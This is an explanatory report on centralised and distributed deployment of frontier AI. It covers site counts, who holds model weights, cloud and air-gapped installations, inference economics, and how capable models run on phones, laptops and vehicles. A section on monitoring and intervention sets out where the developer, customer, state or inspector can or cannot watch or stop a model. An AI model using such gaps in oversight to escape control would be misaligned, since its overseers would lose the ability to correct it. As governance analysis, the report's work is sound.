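# Centralised and distributed deployment of frontier AI, and what each does to monitoring and control

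## What do centralised and distributed deployment mean?

Deployment is the stage at which people put an artificial intelligence (AI) model to use. In centralised deployment, the model runs at a few sites under one administrator, and users connect to it over a network, as they do with ChatGPT. In distributed deployment, copies of the model run at many sites, some of which may move about or have no network connection. One party may administer all the sites, or each may have its own administrator. A translation model that works on a phone in flight mode is an example of distributed deployment.

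The choice between centralised and distributed deployment matters most for frontier models, which are the most capable general-purpose models at a given date. It affects how well they perform, how well they withstand failure, attack or theft, and who can see what a model is doing and stop it. Much of the discussion is confused because "distributed" can refer to where the machines are, who has a copy of the model, or who runs the software. An arrangement can be distributed in one of these senses and fully centralised in another.

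### Models, weights and copies

A model of this kind is essentially a very large file of numbers, called weights. The developer sets the weights through training, in which a program feeds the model vast amounts of text and other data and gradually adjusts the weights to improve its output. Running the finished model to answer a question or carry out a task is called inference, and it usually doesn't change the weights. Weights can be copied like any other file, and a copy works as well as the original. Anyone with a copy and enough hardware can run the model, with or without the developer's permission.

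The hardware consists mostly of accelerators, chips for AI computation such as Nvidia's H100. The largest models do not fit in the memory of one accelerator, so several have to share the work, and they exchange data so often that engineers pack them tightly into cabinets known as racks. One widely used Nvidia rack holds 72 accelerators and draws over 100 kilowatts, about ten times the usual figure in a data centre that does no AI work, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. (Epoch AI is a research organisation that estimates, among other things, how much AI hardware exists and who has it.)

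An installation is one running copy of a model, together with the hardware and software that serve it. A site is one physical location where accelerators run, from a single rack in a basement to a campus that draws a gigawatt. The number of sites is a better guide to whether a deployment is centralised than the number of installations, because a popular service needs many installations and they may all be in the same building.

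Users seldom notice how far away the data centre is. In an example from Epoch AI, a signal takes about 12.5 milliseconds to travel from Texas to New York, while a model that produces 100 words a second takes ten seconds to write a thousand-word reply. Even a data centre on the Moon would add only about two seconds. Driverless cars and some video games may need faster responses than a distant data centre can give, and a user with no connection needs a model that runs locally. For most work with language models, though, a developer can put the machines wherever electricity is easiest to get.

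### The range of arrangements

At the centralised end, a developer runs the model in data centres and users reach it over the internet. Users send requests and receive output, while the weights stay in the data centres. The developer does not have to own the buildings or the chips. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from cloud companies. Developers sometimes rent from competitors. For example, Epoch AI lists Anthropic as the user of Colossus 1, a large site owned by SpaceXAI, which develops the Grok models.

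In a more distributed arrangement, a cloud company hosts the model and sells access to it from data centres in many parts of the world. The developer gives the cloud company a copy of the weights under contract, and the cloud company's staff keep the model running.

The model can also run on hardware at the customer's location. In a sealed installation, the machines are on the customer's premises and may be air-gapped, meaning they have no connection to outside networks. A bank might want this for its records, and armed forces want it for classified work. A deployable unit is a mobile version, such as a shipping container full of racks or a single rack in the back of a vehicle, and it typically uses whatever power and communications are available. Edge deployment is smaller still. The model runs on or next to the device that uses it, such as a phone or a drone, and the hardware sets a hard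 limit on the model's size.

The last category is open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download and run. There is no limit on how many sites could run them, though the number that do may be limited. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) point out in *Distributed and Decentralised Training* that running such a model at scale still requires specialised hardware, which typically sits in centralised clusters and costs more than most actors can afford. The big cloud companies also host open-weight models for their customers, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. Much of the use of open-weight models may therefore take place in the same kind of data centre as the use of closed models, but nobody can recall the weights once others have downloaded them.

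### Sites, weights and software

These arrangements are better classified by how many sites there are, who holds the weights and who administers the software than by the word "distributed". The administrator keeps the logs, installs updates to the software and can shut it down. The table shows what is usual, though contracts can change most of it.

| Arrangement | Sites | Who holds the weights | Who administers the software |
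|---|---|---|---|
| Developer-run data centres | Few | Developer, often on rented machines | Developer |
| Third party's cloud | Several to dozens | Cloud company, under contract | Cloud company, sometimes the developer |
| Sealed installation | One or a few per customer | Customer has a copy on its premises | Customer or its contractor |
| Container or vehicle rack | Many, and they move | Each unit carries a copy | Its crew, or a central office when there is a link |
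| Phone or drone | Up to millions | Each device carries a copy | Device maker or owner |
| Open weights | No limit | Anyone who downloads them | Whoever runs each copy |

A deployment's entry in one column does not determine its entries in the others. For example, Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, sells Anthropic's Claude models through two services that a customer can buy through the same account, but a different company operates each. Anthropic operates Claude Platform on AWS, although customers sign in with AWS credentials and pay an AWS bill. For workspaces created before 18 September 2026, Anthropic may run inference outside AWS. AWS operates Amazon Bedrock and processes customers' data there without sharing it with Anthropic.

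Bedrock also has many sites under one administrator. In each AWS region that offers the service, AWS keeps one deployment account for each developer whose models it sells. AWS staff own these accounts and operate them as one service, under one set of controls, across all regions. The developers have no access to any of the accounts, and would have none even if Bedrock ran at a single site.

A sizeable part of the business involves models running inside other companies' products. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* says that a developer may lack operational control over the computing used in these cases. Epoch counts this computing as the developer's only if the developer's own accounts do, and it estimates that the choice of whether to count it could shift its estimates for OpenAI and Anthropic by about 10 to 25 per cent.

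Deployment on phones is the opposite case to a closed single site. The weights are on millions of handsets, but a manufacturer that can push updates to every handset it has sold keeps almost all control of the software, provided the handsets come online.

In distributed training, which is separate from distributed deployment, several distant data centres share the work of producing one set of weights. Kryś and colleagues use the term only for training that one party coordinates, as OpenAI did with GPT-4.5. They call training "decentralised" when a community supplies the machines and no central party coordinates the work. This separates where the machines are from who controls them, a distinction that also applies to deployment. How a developer trains a model does not determine how anyone will deploy it, since weights trained on a single campus can end up on a million phones.

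### Monitoring, intervention and the four overseers

Monitoring means observing the requests a model receives, the output it produces and the actions it takes. Intervention means changing, restricting, stopping or withdrawing a model in use. A developer that runs its own service can do both, but in other deployments a party may be able to do only one.

Companies that rent out computing are the clearest case of a strong power to intervene combined with rather weak monitoring. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) examines what such a company could do on behalf of a regulator. From billing records and basic data on hardware behaviour, the company could probably tell a large training run from an inference service and measure how much computing each used. Without access to the customer's code and data, it could not establish finer details, such as which data went into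 training or whether the customer had run a particular safety test. It can still cut the customer off. An inspector who receives copies of the logs but cannot shut anything down is in the reverse position.

Heim and colleagues' conceptual analysis concerns companies that rent out raw hardware. A cloud company that serves the model itself handles the content more directly. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS may question a customer about apparent violations and may suspend the customer's access to any model.

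Four parties commonly have a claim to watch or stop a model, and "overseer" can mean any of them. The developer wants to catch misuse, fix faults and withdraw a version that turns out to be dangerous. The customer wants a record of what the model did on its behalf, usually wants to keep that record to itself, and wants a model it relies on to keep running. A state may want the power to shut a model down, or to prevent a foreign company or government from doing so. An inspector from a regulator, an international body or an independent auditor wants enough evidence to check claims about a model, while the inspected party generally wants to reveal no more than it must.

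These wishes conflict even in ordinary commerce. Some developers will let AWS sell their models only if people review what customers do with them, while customers choose Bedrock partly so that the developer will not see their data. AWS's *Data retention* describes a compromise in which AWS staff carry out the review inside AWS's systems and the developer never sees the content. The developer therefore has to trust AWS to check for misuse. The conflict is harder to settle when the customer is a state, because the party that wants privacy and uninterrupted service can also make law.

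A phrase such as "easier to control" is therefore incomplete without specifying for whom. Moving a model from the developer's service to a sealed room in a ministry takes control from the developer and gives it to the ministry. An outside inspector may have no access in either place.

### How concentrated the computing is now

The largest sites have reached the gigawatt scale. They are ranked below by the electrical power available to their computing hardware, using Epoch AI's figures from late November 2026. An H100-equivalent is a unit of computing capacity equal to the peak performance of one H100 chip at low-precision (8-bit) arithmetic.

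| Site | Owner | Power (megawatts) | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Memphis | SpaceXAI | 1,246 | 1,475,000 |
| New Carlisle | Amazon | 1,037 | 818,000 |
| Stargate Abilene | Oracle | 824 | 1,019,000 |
| Prometheus | Meta | 676 | 770,000 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | 636 | 769,000 |

The order is uncertain. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), dated 6 November, still listed Colossus 2 at 946 megawatts and put New Carlisle first. Epoch AI works from satellite images, permits and company statements, and expects about four in five of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure. The trend towards larger sites is clearer. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for power at one site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. Epoch AI expects a campus that Microsoft is building in Wisconsin to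 reach about 2,263 megawatts in 2028.

Together the five sites in the table have 4.4 gigawatts, more than a quarter of the 15.7 gigawatts at the 99 sites that Epoch AI covers. That list is far from complete. In September, when it had 86 sites, Epoch AI estimated that they held 44 per cent of the world's AI computing. Sites below about 100 megawatts are harder to find, though they matter most for distributed deployment. The figures also don't separate deployment from other uses, since one site may train models, run experiments and serve users, sometimes for several companies at once. Inference is still a large part of the total. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI used about half of its computing in 2025 for inference and the rest for research and training.

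Ownership of AI computing is more concentrated than its location. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 per cent of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Google alone has around a quarter of the AI computing that chipmakers have sold since 2022, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*.

The five developers at the frontier were using roughly a third of the world's AI computing capacity. Epoch AI's central estimates of their use in December 2025, in H100-equivalents, are 1.74 million for OpenAI, 1.58 million for Google DeepMind, 1.19 million for Anthropic, just under 1 million for Meta's frontier laboratory and 0.6 million for SpaceXAI. These add up to about 6.1 million, with wide margins of error, compared with a world total of 17.1 million in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Epoch AI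 likewise concludes that most AI computing probably goes to other purposes. Others therefore use a great deal of AI hardware, some of which could run an open-weight or stolen model.

The United States has received 72 per cent of AI computing since 2022 and China about 10 per cent, including chips China makes itself, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) gives Chinese companies just over 5 per cent, but that figure counts chips by owner and leaves out smuggled chips, which made up roughly a third of China's computing through 2025 by Epoch AI's median estimate. Individual sites differ even more than national totals. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has an estimated 7 per cent of the capacity of Colossus 2.

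National shares of computing capacity indicate which government could send officials to a site or cut its power. They are a poor guide to who is using the machines, because customers can use many of them remotely through cloud services, as *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) notes.

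## Why do the strongest models run in large data centres?

The largest models don't fit in an ordinary computer, and running one for thousands of people at once costs far less per person than running it for one. Both facts favour large, busy installations, but they don't explain why AI companies build gigawatt campuses. A very large model can run on a rack or two of hardware, and an operator can put copies wherever there is power and enough demand.

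### Serving one request

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Before a model can serve anyone, its operator loads the weights from storage into the accelerators' memory, where they stay from one request to the next. Developers usually give a model's size as its number of parameters, meaning the number of weights. The memory it takes up follows directly:

*memory for weights = number of parameters × bytes per parameter*

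DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, and Mistral, a French one, have both released very large models that use about one byte per parameter.

When a request comes in, the accelerators first work through the prompt, a stage that engineers call prefill. All the tokens of the prompt are already there, so the chips can process them together, and one pass through the weights serves the whole batch of text. The reply takes longer. The model generates it one token at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it, and every new token takes another pass through the weights. The chips have to fetch those weights from memory each time, which sets a minimum time for each token:

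*least time per token = bytes read ÷ memory bandwidth*

Memory bandwidth is the rate at which a chip can read its own memory. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, estimates that an H100 chip takes about 24 milliseconds to read all 80 gigabytes of its memory, a bandwidth of roughly 3.3 terabytes a second. Mistral (2026) charges three times as much for output as for input on its largest model, Mistral Large 4, at $2.10 and 70 cents per million tokens respectively.

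The chips also need memory for the conversation. In a step called attention, the model relates each new token to all the earlier ones. To avoid repeating work, the software stores some intermediate results for every earlier token in an attention cache, or KV cache (for "keys" and "values"). Its size is the number of values stored per token in each layer, times the number of layers, the number of tokens and the bytes per value. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) reports that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B needs 516 kilobytes per token and DeepSeek-V3 only 70. For a conversation of 5,000 tokens, that is 2.6 GB against 0.35 GB. The chips also have to read the cache for every new token, and two users with different conversations can't share it.

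### One user on Mistral Large 4

Large 4 is a mixture-of-experts model with about 1.05 trillion parameters. Most of them belong to sub-networks called experts, and each token passes through only a few of these, whereas a dense model uses all its parameters for every token. Maier (2026) reports in *Le Chonk on the Scales* that each token goes through 4 of 128 experts plus one expert that all tokens share. That makes 49 billion active parameters per token, or 52 billion by Mistral's count, which includes the layers that turn tokens into numbers and back.

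At one byte per parameter, the weights take up 1,050 GB. Thirteen H100s hold only 1,040 GB, so the model needs fourteen, which leaves about 70 GB for attention caches. All the experts have to be in memory, even though each token uses only a few of them, because the next token may use different ones.

Generating each token for a single user requires reading about 49 GB from memory. One H100 has the bandwidth to do this in 15 milliseconds. The fourteen chips would take about one millisecond if they split the reading perfectly, but in practice exchanging results adds time.

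The arithmetic takes much less time than reading the model's parameters from memory. Each token needs about two operations per active parameter, or 98 billion. DeepSeek's *open infra index* (2025) lists software that reaches 1,350 trillion operations a second on chips of the H100's generation. At that rate, one chip would finish the token's arithmetic in 0.07 milliseconds. With a single user, the most expensive part of the machine is therefore idle more than 99 per cent of the time.

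### What more users change

The remedy is batching. Once a chip has fetched a weight from memory, it can apply it to the tokens of many users before fetching the next one. In a dense model, the cost per user falls almost in proportion to the number of users until the arithmetic takes as long as the reading. Erdil gives the batch size at which this happens:

*best batch = bytes per parameter × operations per second ÷ (2 × memory bandwidth)*

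With the H100 figures above, and ignoring the attention caches, a dense model can serve about 200 users in roughly the time it takes to serve one. Beyond 200, each user waits longer and the cost per token stops falling, so the operator does better to start a second copy.

Mixture-of-experts models benefit more slowly, because different users' tokens go to different experts and the chips then have more weights to fetch. If the choice of experts is random, Erdil calculates the share of experts that a batch of *b* tokens needs as

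*1 − (1 − 1/s)^b*

where *s* is the total number of experts divided by the number each token uses. For Large 4, *s* is 128 ÷ 4 = 32. From its total and active parameter counts, about 1,030 billion parameters must be in the selectable experts and about 17 billion in parts that every token uses. The formula then gives the following amounts of reading at one byte per parameter.

| Users served at once | Share of experts needed | Weights read (GB) | Reading per user's token (GB) |
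|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 49 | 49 |
| 8 | 22% | 248 | 31 |
| 32 | 64% | 674 | 21 |
| 128 | 98% | 1,029 | 8 |
| 1,024 | 100% | 1,047 | 1 |

Serving eight users at once requires reading five times as much weight data from memory as serving one, so batching them cuts the reading per user by only about a third, compared with seven-eighths in a dense model. With 128 users, nearly all the experts are in use, and further users add almost no reading. On Large 4, the arithmetic takes less time than the reading until about 4,300 people are using the model at once, about twenty times the figure for a dense model.

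A mixture-of-experts model helps a lone user because the chips can skip most of the weights, and it helps a very large service because each token needs about a twentieth of the arithmetic of a dense model of the same size. A small organisation, such as an office with thirty people online, has to pay for all the memory and gets relatively little of either benefit. Actual use is also less even than in the formula, since some experts receive more tokens than others and the chips holding them can delay the rest.

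### Fast links between chips

The experts of a large model are spread across many chips, so each token's data has to travel to the right chips and back in every layer. Zhao and colleagues at DeepSeek calculate how much this limits the speed of DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active. They assume that each chip handles 32 tokens at a time and that each token goes to nine experts. A token consists of about 7,000 numbers at this stage, and each number takes up one byte on the way out and two on the way back. Over InfiniBand, a common data-centre network, at 50 GB a second, one such exchange takes 121 microseconds. DeepSeek alternates between two half-batches, computing on one while the other's data travels, so each of the 61 layers needs two exchanges. Together, the exchanges take 14.76 milliseconds per token, or 67 tokens a second.

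Inside one of Nvidia's 72-accelerator racks, where the links carry 900 GB a second, the same calculation gives 0.82 milliseconds per token, or about 1,200 tokens a second. Zhao and colleagues stress that this figure is untested, and it leaves out most of what slows real systems down, but it shows how large the gain from packing chips into one rack could be. Nvidia, which sells the racks, also names communication as one of the biggest bottlenecks when experts are spread over many chips. vLLM, an open-source project for serving models, recorded DeepSeek's model generating text and found that the chips spent far longer sending data to one another than the small amount of computation would suggest.

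Adding chips makes a model run faster only up to a point, even for an operator who doesn't care about cost. Each chip has less data to read, but more chips have to wait for one another in every layer. In a simplified model of H100s, Erdil finds that Llama 3 70B is fastest on 26 accelerators, at 234 tokens a second, and that GPT-4, based on an unofficial account of its design, is fastest on 173, at 56 tokens a second. These estimates ignore long conversations and round off many details, but they come within about a factor of two of the best speeds that commercial services had reached with two Llama models.

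### Measured systems

DeepSeek published unusually detailed figures for its service over 24 hours on 27 and 28 February 2025, which Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism* reproduces. The service ran on H800s, a version of the H100 with slower links that Nvidia made for China under American export rules. Separate groups of servers, with eight chips per server, read prompts and generated replies. Each group for reading prompts had 4 servers, and each group for generating replies had 18, or 144 chips. Nine 80 GB chips could have held the weights, but DeepSeek used sixteen times as many for generating replies so that each chip would hold only a couple of experts per layer and receive enough tokens for each of them.

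Each server processed about 73,700 tokens a second when reading prompts, including cached text, or 14,800 when generating. Each user received 20 to 22 tokens a second, so a server generating text must have been handling about 700 conversations at once, and a full group of 18 servers over 12,000. The conversations averaged almost 5,000 tokens, so their attention caches filled about 31 GB of each chip's memory. With a cache as large per token as Llama 3.1 405B's, the same conversations would have needed over 220 GB per chip, and each server would have had to handle far fewer conversations at once.

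DeepSeek put the day's hardware cost at $87,072, assuming each chip rents for $2 an hour. It generated 168 billion tokens, so a million output tokens cost about 52 cents, including the cost of reading prompts. DeepSeek also announced a 545 per cent profit margin, but that assumes it sold every token at the full price of its R1 model. Its actual revenue was much lower because its website and app were free.

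Zhao and colleagues mention that the complete DeepSeek-V3 model can run at nearly 20 tokens a second on a server costing about $10,000, with one consumer graphics card. That is about the same speed as DeepSeek's customers got. If the server ran without a break for three years, its output would cost about $5 per million tokens before electricity, ten times DeepSeek's figure. Few private machines are used nearly that much, so the cost per token would usually be higher.

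Others have reproduced DeepSeek's results. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) describes a copy of the system on 12 servers with eight H100s each. With prompts of 2,000 tokens, each server read 52,300 tokens a second and generated 22,300. vLLM reports generating 2,200 tokens a second on each H200, a successor to the H100 with more memory, or about 17,600 on a server of eight. Both results come from tests with chosen workloads, whereas DeepSeek's figures come from a day of ordinary traffic, so it isn't clear that either system is better than DeepSeek's.

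Such numbers also go out of date quickly. In *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time*, Shan, Quilici and Chen (2026) tracked a newer DeepSeek model with 1.6 trillion parameters on Nvidia, AMD and Huawei hardware, and reported a hundredfold improvement in 26 days. Presumably this came mostly from better software.

### Does a large model need a large site?

The argument so far supports installations of perhaps a few hundred chips, but not putting all the installations in one place. One user's reply doesn't depend on what the model is writing for somebody else, so an operator can run many copies of the model and send each request to any of them. As Erdil notes, the copies don't need to communicate once a request reaches one of them.

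DeepSeek's service already ran as a set of copies of two models. At the speeds DeepSeek reported, about 130 servers were generating text at an average moment, or roughly seven groups of 18. Each group could have been in a different city, along with some machines to read prompts. At its busiest, the whole service used 278 servers with 2,224 accelerators, well under 1 per cent of Colossus 2's capacity today.

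The minimum hardware needed to run a large model is smaller still. Mistral says its previous flagship, the 675-billion-parameter Large 3, runs on a single server. Large 4 needs fourteen H100s on paper, but newer accelerators have more memory, and all the examples in its official description use eight, according to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*. Lautier's *Mistral Large 4* reports that the official 4-bit version, which takes up about 610 GB, needs four Nvidia B200 or B300 chips. A more heavily compressed copy has run on one Apple computer at about 15 tokens a second, according to Spider's Web's *Najpotężniejsze AI z Europy dostępne za darmo* (2026).

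Large 4 is not a frontier model, however. Lautier places it fifth among open-weight models on one general index, and the leading closed developers don't publish their models' sizes. Even with only 80 GB on each of its 72 accelerators, a rack would have 5.8 terabytes of memory, enough for the weights of a model five times the size of Large 4 at one byte per parameter. Current chips have considerably more. Unless the closed models are many times larger than the largest open ones, the smallest practical unit for a frontier model is closer to a rack than to a campus. Running one cheaply may take two or three racks and several thousand simultaneous users.

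Splitting the service between sites makes it more expensive to run, partly because of the caches. DeepSeek found 56 per cent of its input tokens in a cache on disk, because users continue old conversations or send the same documents again. If a user's next message goes to a different site, the machines there have to process the whole conversation again or fetch the cache over the network. Mistral charges 7 cents per million tokens for input already in its cache, a tenth of the normal price, which suggests how much an operator can save by sending users back to the same site.

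### Distance from the user

Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) describes inference as sensitive to delay and argues that sites near users can improve performance and reduce the cost of moving data. For text, distance adds little delay, even across an ocean. Epoch AI estimates that a signal takes about 50 milliseconds to travel from Texas to Tokyo, about as long as DeepSeek's users waited for a single token, and the prompt and reply each need to make the crossing only once.

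The amount of data is also small. At about four bytes per token, everything DeepSeek's service wrote on that day in February 2025 comes to about 670 GB, or an average of 62 megabits a second before the overhead of sending it to individual users. A good household connection could carry that. Brookings' point is stronger for video, which is much bulkier, and for spoken conversation, where people notice short pauses. It also applies somewhat to agents, which are models that work through a task in many steps and use other software along the way. If that software is on the customer's premises in Tokyo and the model is in Texas, a hundred steps add ten seconds of travel time, which few customers would notice on a task that takes an hour.

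Distance matters far more between chips that run the same copy of a model. If an operator divided DeepSeek-V3's experts between Texas and New York, each token would need data from the other site in most of the model's 61 layers. With two crossings per layer at 12.5 milliseconds each, a token would take about a second and a half. Putting the first half of the layers at one site and the second half at the other would add only 25 milliseconds per token, because each token would cross twice. Users would still get slower service than from a complete copy at each site, and the operator would save only memory.

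### What a campus adds

Training is the main reason to put so many accelerators in one place. The chips in a training run all work on the same set of weights, and after each step they must combine their changes before continuing, which inference doesn't require. In 2025 Epoch AI projected that the largest training run would need about 2.5 million H100-equivalents within two years and that a single planned Microsoft site would have twice that capacity, so companies would not be forced to train across several sites. Some might still do so to use spare power in different places, but one large site needs only one set of permits and has fewer network connections that can fail during a run. Once training ends, the same machines can serve users.

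A large site can also share its machines between more kinds of work. DeepSeek's demand for inference fell at night, so it used an average of 227 servers against a peak of 278 and gave the spare servers to research and training. A customer with a single rack may have no other use for it overnight. Small sites also face proportionally larger random swings in demand. If requests arrive independently, a site that handles an average of 100 at a time will often be 10 per cent above or below that number, while one that handles 10,000 will usually be within 1 or 2 per cent. The small site therefore has to keep a larger share of its capacity in reserve or let its users wait.

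Maintenance is also easier on a campus, for similar reasons. In an installation of fourteen H100s with no spare, the failure of one chip stops the model, because every chip holds part of the weights. On a campus, technicians already on site can replace the chip from a shared stock. Software improvements, such as those Shan and colleagues measured, are also easier to install and test when the machines are alike and belong to one operator. An organisation that runs its own copy has to keep up with these improvements itself or accept higher costs.

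Long agent runs can fill many racks even for a single customer. Mistral compares coding agents by their average use per task in millions of tokens, and a customer can run many copies at once on parts of a project. If a thousand copies of a model each have 100,000 tokens of conversation in memory, with a cache as compact as DeepSeek-V3's, the caches alone need 7 terabytes, more than the total memory of a rack of 72 accelerators with 80 GB each. The copies mostly exchange text and files, so their racks could be in different cities, but a campus makes it easier to find a few dozen free racks at short notice.

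## How much capability fits in a small or mobile installation?

In 2026, laptops began to run models that score about as well on general tests as the leading models of mid-2025, and a server in the back of a truck can run open-weight models with a trillion parameters. These scores don't reflect much of what a small installation gives up, mainly factual knowledge and speed on long tasks.

### From a phone to a shipping container

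The table gives examples of open-weight models that fit in installations of different sizes when compressed to roughly half a byte per parameter. The speed for the phone is a maximum calculated from its memory bandwidth.

| Installation | Power for the chips | Memory | A model that fits | Tokens a second for one user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone | About 10 watts | 8 GB | K2 Horizon 7B | Under 16 |
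| Laptop or graphics card | Up to a few hundred watts | 24 to 128 GB | Qwen3.8 27B | About 20 on a laptop |
| Vehicle | A few kilowatts | 600 GB to 1 TB | Kimi K2 Thinking (1 trillion) | About 15 on two desktop computers |
| Container with four racks | Over 400 kilowatts | 23 TB or more | DeepSeek V4 Pro (1.7 trillion) | 20 or more, for thousands of users |

*Intelligence per Watt* (Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues, 2025) tested an iPhone 16 Pro alongside larger machines. Running a model with 4 billion parameters, the phone answered 38 per cent of the test questions correctly and took 37 seconds per question. An Apple desktop with an M4 Max chip answered 44.5 per cent correctly with the same model and took 3.5 seconds per question. Despite taking longer, the phone used less than half as much energy per question, because it drew under 10 watts and the desktop drew 240.

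Phone-sized models have improved since then. In November 2026, *Comparisons of Small Open Source AI Models (4B-40B)*, from the AI testing company Artificial Analysis, gave K2 Horizon 7B 263 points on the company's Progress Index. Google's Gemma 4 31B, released in April with more than four times as many parameters, got 254. At half a byte per parameter, K2 Horizon 7B takes up just under 4 GB.

The two highest-ranked models on that list, Nanbeige4.3-33B (306 points) and Alibaba's Qwen3.8 27B (303), fit on a laptop or a good graphics card. In August, Qwen3.8 27B scored 52 on Artificial Analysis' older and better-known Intelligence Index. It matched GPT-5.6 Luna, a commercial OpenAI model, and was one point below two open-weight models with 753 billion and 1.7 trillion parameters (Willison, *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*, 2026). GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest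 of OpenAI's three GPT-5.6 models, had scored 59 in July (Artificial Analysis, *Four frontier launches in eight days*, 2026).

Qwen 3.8 27B runs slowly on a laptop. In the Hacker News thread of the same name, Willison reported that a 17 GB copy on his MacBook Pro took 21 minutes to draw a pelican on a bicycle. It generated about 22,300 reasoning tokens and 3,200 output tokens, at about 20 tokens a second.

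A vehicle can carry far more memory. Willison (2025) reports that the developer Awni Hannun ran Kimi K2 Thinking on two Apple desktops with 512 GB of memory each. That setup could serve one or two people. Serving a whole headquarters takes data-centre chips, such as the four Nvidia B200s that the 4-bit version of Mistral Large 4 needs. Saad-Falcon and colleagues measured 883 watts on a busy B200, so four would draw about 3.5 kilowatts. A small generator could power them along with the rest of the server and its cooling.

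A container with four racks of 72 accelerators would have 288 in total, twice as many as DeepSeek used in 2025 to generate text for over 12,000 conversations at once. It could run any open-weight model, and probably a closed frontier model if the developer supplied the weights. The difficulties at this size are fuel, cooling and repairs. A diesel generator burns about a quarter of a litre per kilowatt-hour, so supplying 400 kilowatts would take roughly 2,400 litres a day.

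### Quantisation

Quantisation means storing each weight with fewer bits. At 16 bits, or two bytes, a model with 27 billion parameters takes up 54 GB, which is too much for any gaming card. At 8 bits it takes up 27 GB and at 4 bits 13.5 GB. Compressed files keep some weights at higher precision, so Epoch AI assumes an average of 0.54 bytes per parameter, or 14.6 GB. Its calculation for an Nvidia RTX 4090, a gaming card with 24 GB, is:

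*weights (14.6 GB) + attention cache (7.1 GB) + other software (2.1 GB) = 23.8 GB*

Epoch AI's calculation assumes a cache of 8,000 tokens. On the same assumptions, a model that reasons for 20,000 tokens before it answers would need 16 GB for its cache and would no longer fit even on an RTX 5090, which has 32 GB. Newer models need less cache memory per token. In a forum post titled *Qwen3.8-27B-MixedInt4-AutoRound*, a user reports room for 2.56 million tokens of cache on an Nvidia DGX Spark, a desktop machine with 128 GB. That is at most 50 kilobytes per token, compared with nearly 900 in Epoch AI's calculation.

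The loss of quality depends on the model, the method and the test. Saad-Falcon and colleagues compared eight models at three levels of precision and found that each halving of the bits lowered accuracy by about 2.5 percentage points. On SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions, Alibaba's Qwen3-14B scored 54.5 per cent at 16 bits, 52 at 8 bits and 49 at 4 bits, while its energy use fell by more than two-thirds. When the forum user compressed Qwen3.8 27B to mostly 4-bit weights, its score on MMLU, an easier test, fell by only 0.57 points.

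Saad-Falcon and colleagues conclude that a large model at low precision usually beats a small one at high precision, but the margin in their own example is small. Qwen3-14B at 4 bits and Qwen3-4B at 16 bits both take up 7 to 8 GB of memory, and the larger model scores 49 per cent to the smaller one's 48.5.

Developers can avoid most of the loss from compression by training a model to work at low precision from the start, as Moonshot did with Kimi K2 Thinking, which it released at 4 bits. Compressing further after training is riskier. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* describes a copy of DeepSeek V4 Flash, a model with 284 billion parameters, in which most weights are compressed to about two bits each. The copy takes up 80.8 GB, so it fits on a 128 GB laptop. The paper gives it an Intelligence Index score of 47, but that is the uncompressed model's score, and the laptop copy may well do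 worse.

### Distillation and sparse activation

In distillation, developers train a small model on the output of a larger one, so that it imitates the larger model's answers and often the reasoning that led to them. DeepSeek did this in January 2025 with a 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 series, using text generated by its own much larger model, R1. In Epoch AI's data, Alibaba's version scored 47 per cent on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, and DeepSeek's scored 62. On MMLU-Pro, which covers a wider range of subjects, the gain was smaller, from 70 to 74.

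One plausible reason for the difference is that a way of reasoning takes less room to store than a large body of facts. Longer reasoning also doesn't recover a fact that the model never stored. Results on tests of factual recall are consistent with this explanation. Artificial Analysis' *Sub-32B open weights models now offer GPT-5 level intelligence* (2026) reports results on AA-Omniscience, a test that penalises wrong answers. Qwen3.5 27B scored −42, the 397-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model −30, and OpenAI's GPT-5 −10, although the 27B model and GPT-5 at its medium setting had the same overall score on the Intelligence Index.

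Sparse activation, used in mixture-of-experts models, saves time and energy but very little memory. The M4 Max can read about 546 GB a second. At 0.54 bytes per parameter, a dense 27B model can therefore generate at most 37 tokens a second on it, while a model with 3 billion active parameters could in theory generate over 300. Qwen3.5 35B A3B is such a model. It needs more memory than the dense Qwen3.5 27B, and in April Artificial Analysis scored it lower on the Intelligence Index, at 37 points against 42.

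Whether a dense or sparse model is the better choice depends on the machine. A gaming card has fast memory but not much of it, which favours dense models. An Apple laptop with 128 GB has plenty of slower memory, so a sparse model makes better use of the hardware.

### How far behind the frontier?

Epoch AI has measured how long frontier performance takes to reach a single gaming graphics card. It compared the best open-weight models small enough for one card with the best models of any kind, fitted a straight line to each group's scores over time, and took the average gap in months between the lines. The lag was 7.4 months on GPQA-Diamond, 7.3 on MMLU-Pro, 6.3 on the Intelligence Index and 12.4 on LM Arena, a site where people vote on which of two answers is better. For example, LG's EXAONE 4.0 32B scored 74 per cent on GPQA-Diamond in July 2025, about seven months after OpenAI's o1 scored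 75. Epoch AI warns that developers of small models are more likely to tune them for particular benchmarks, so the lag in ordinary use may be longer.

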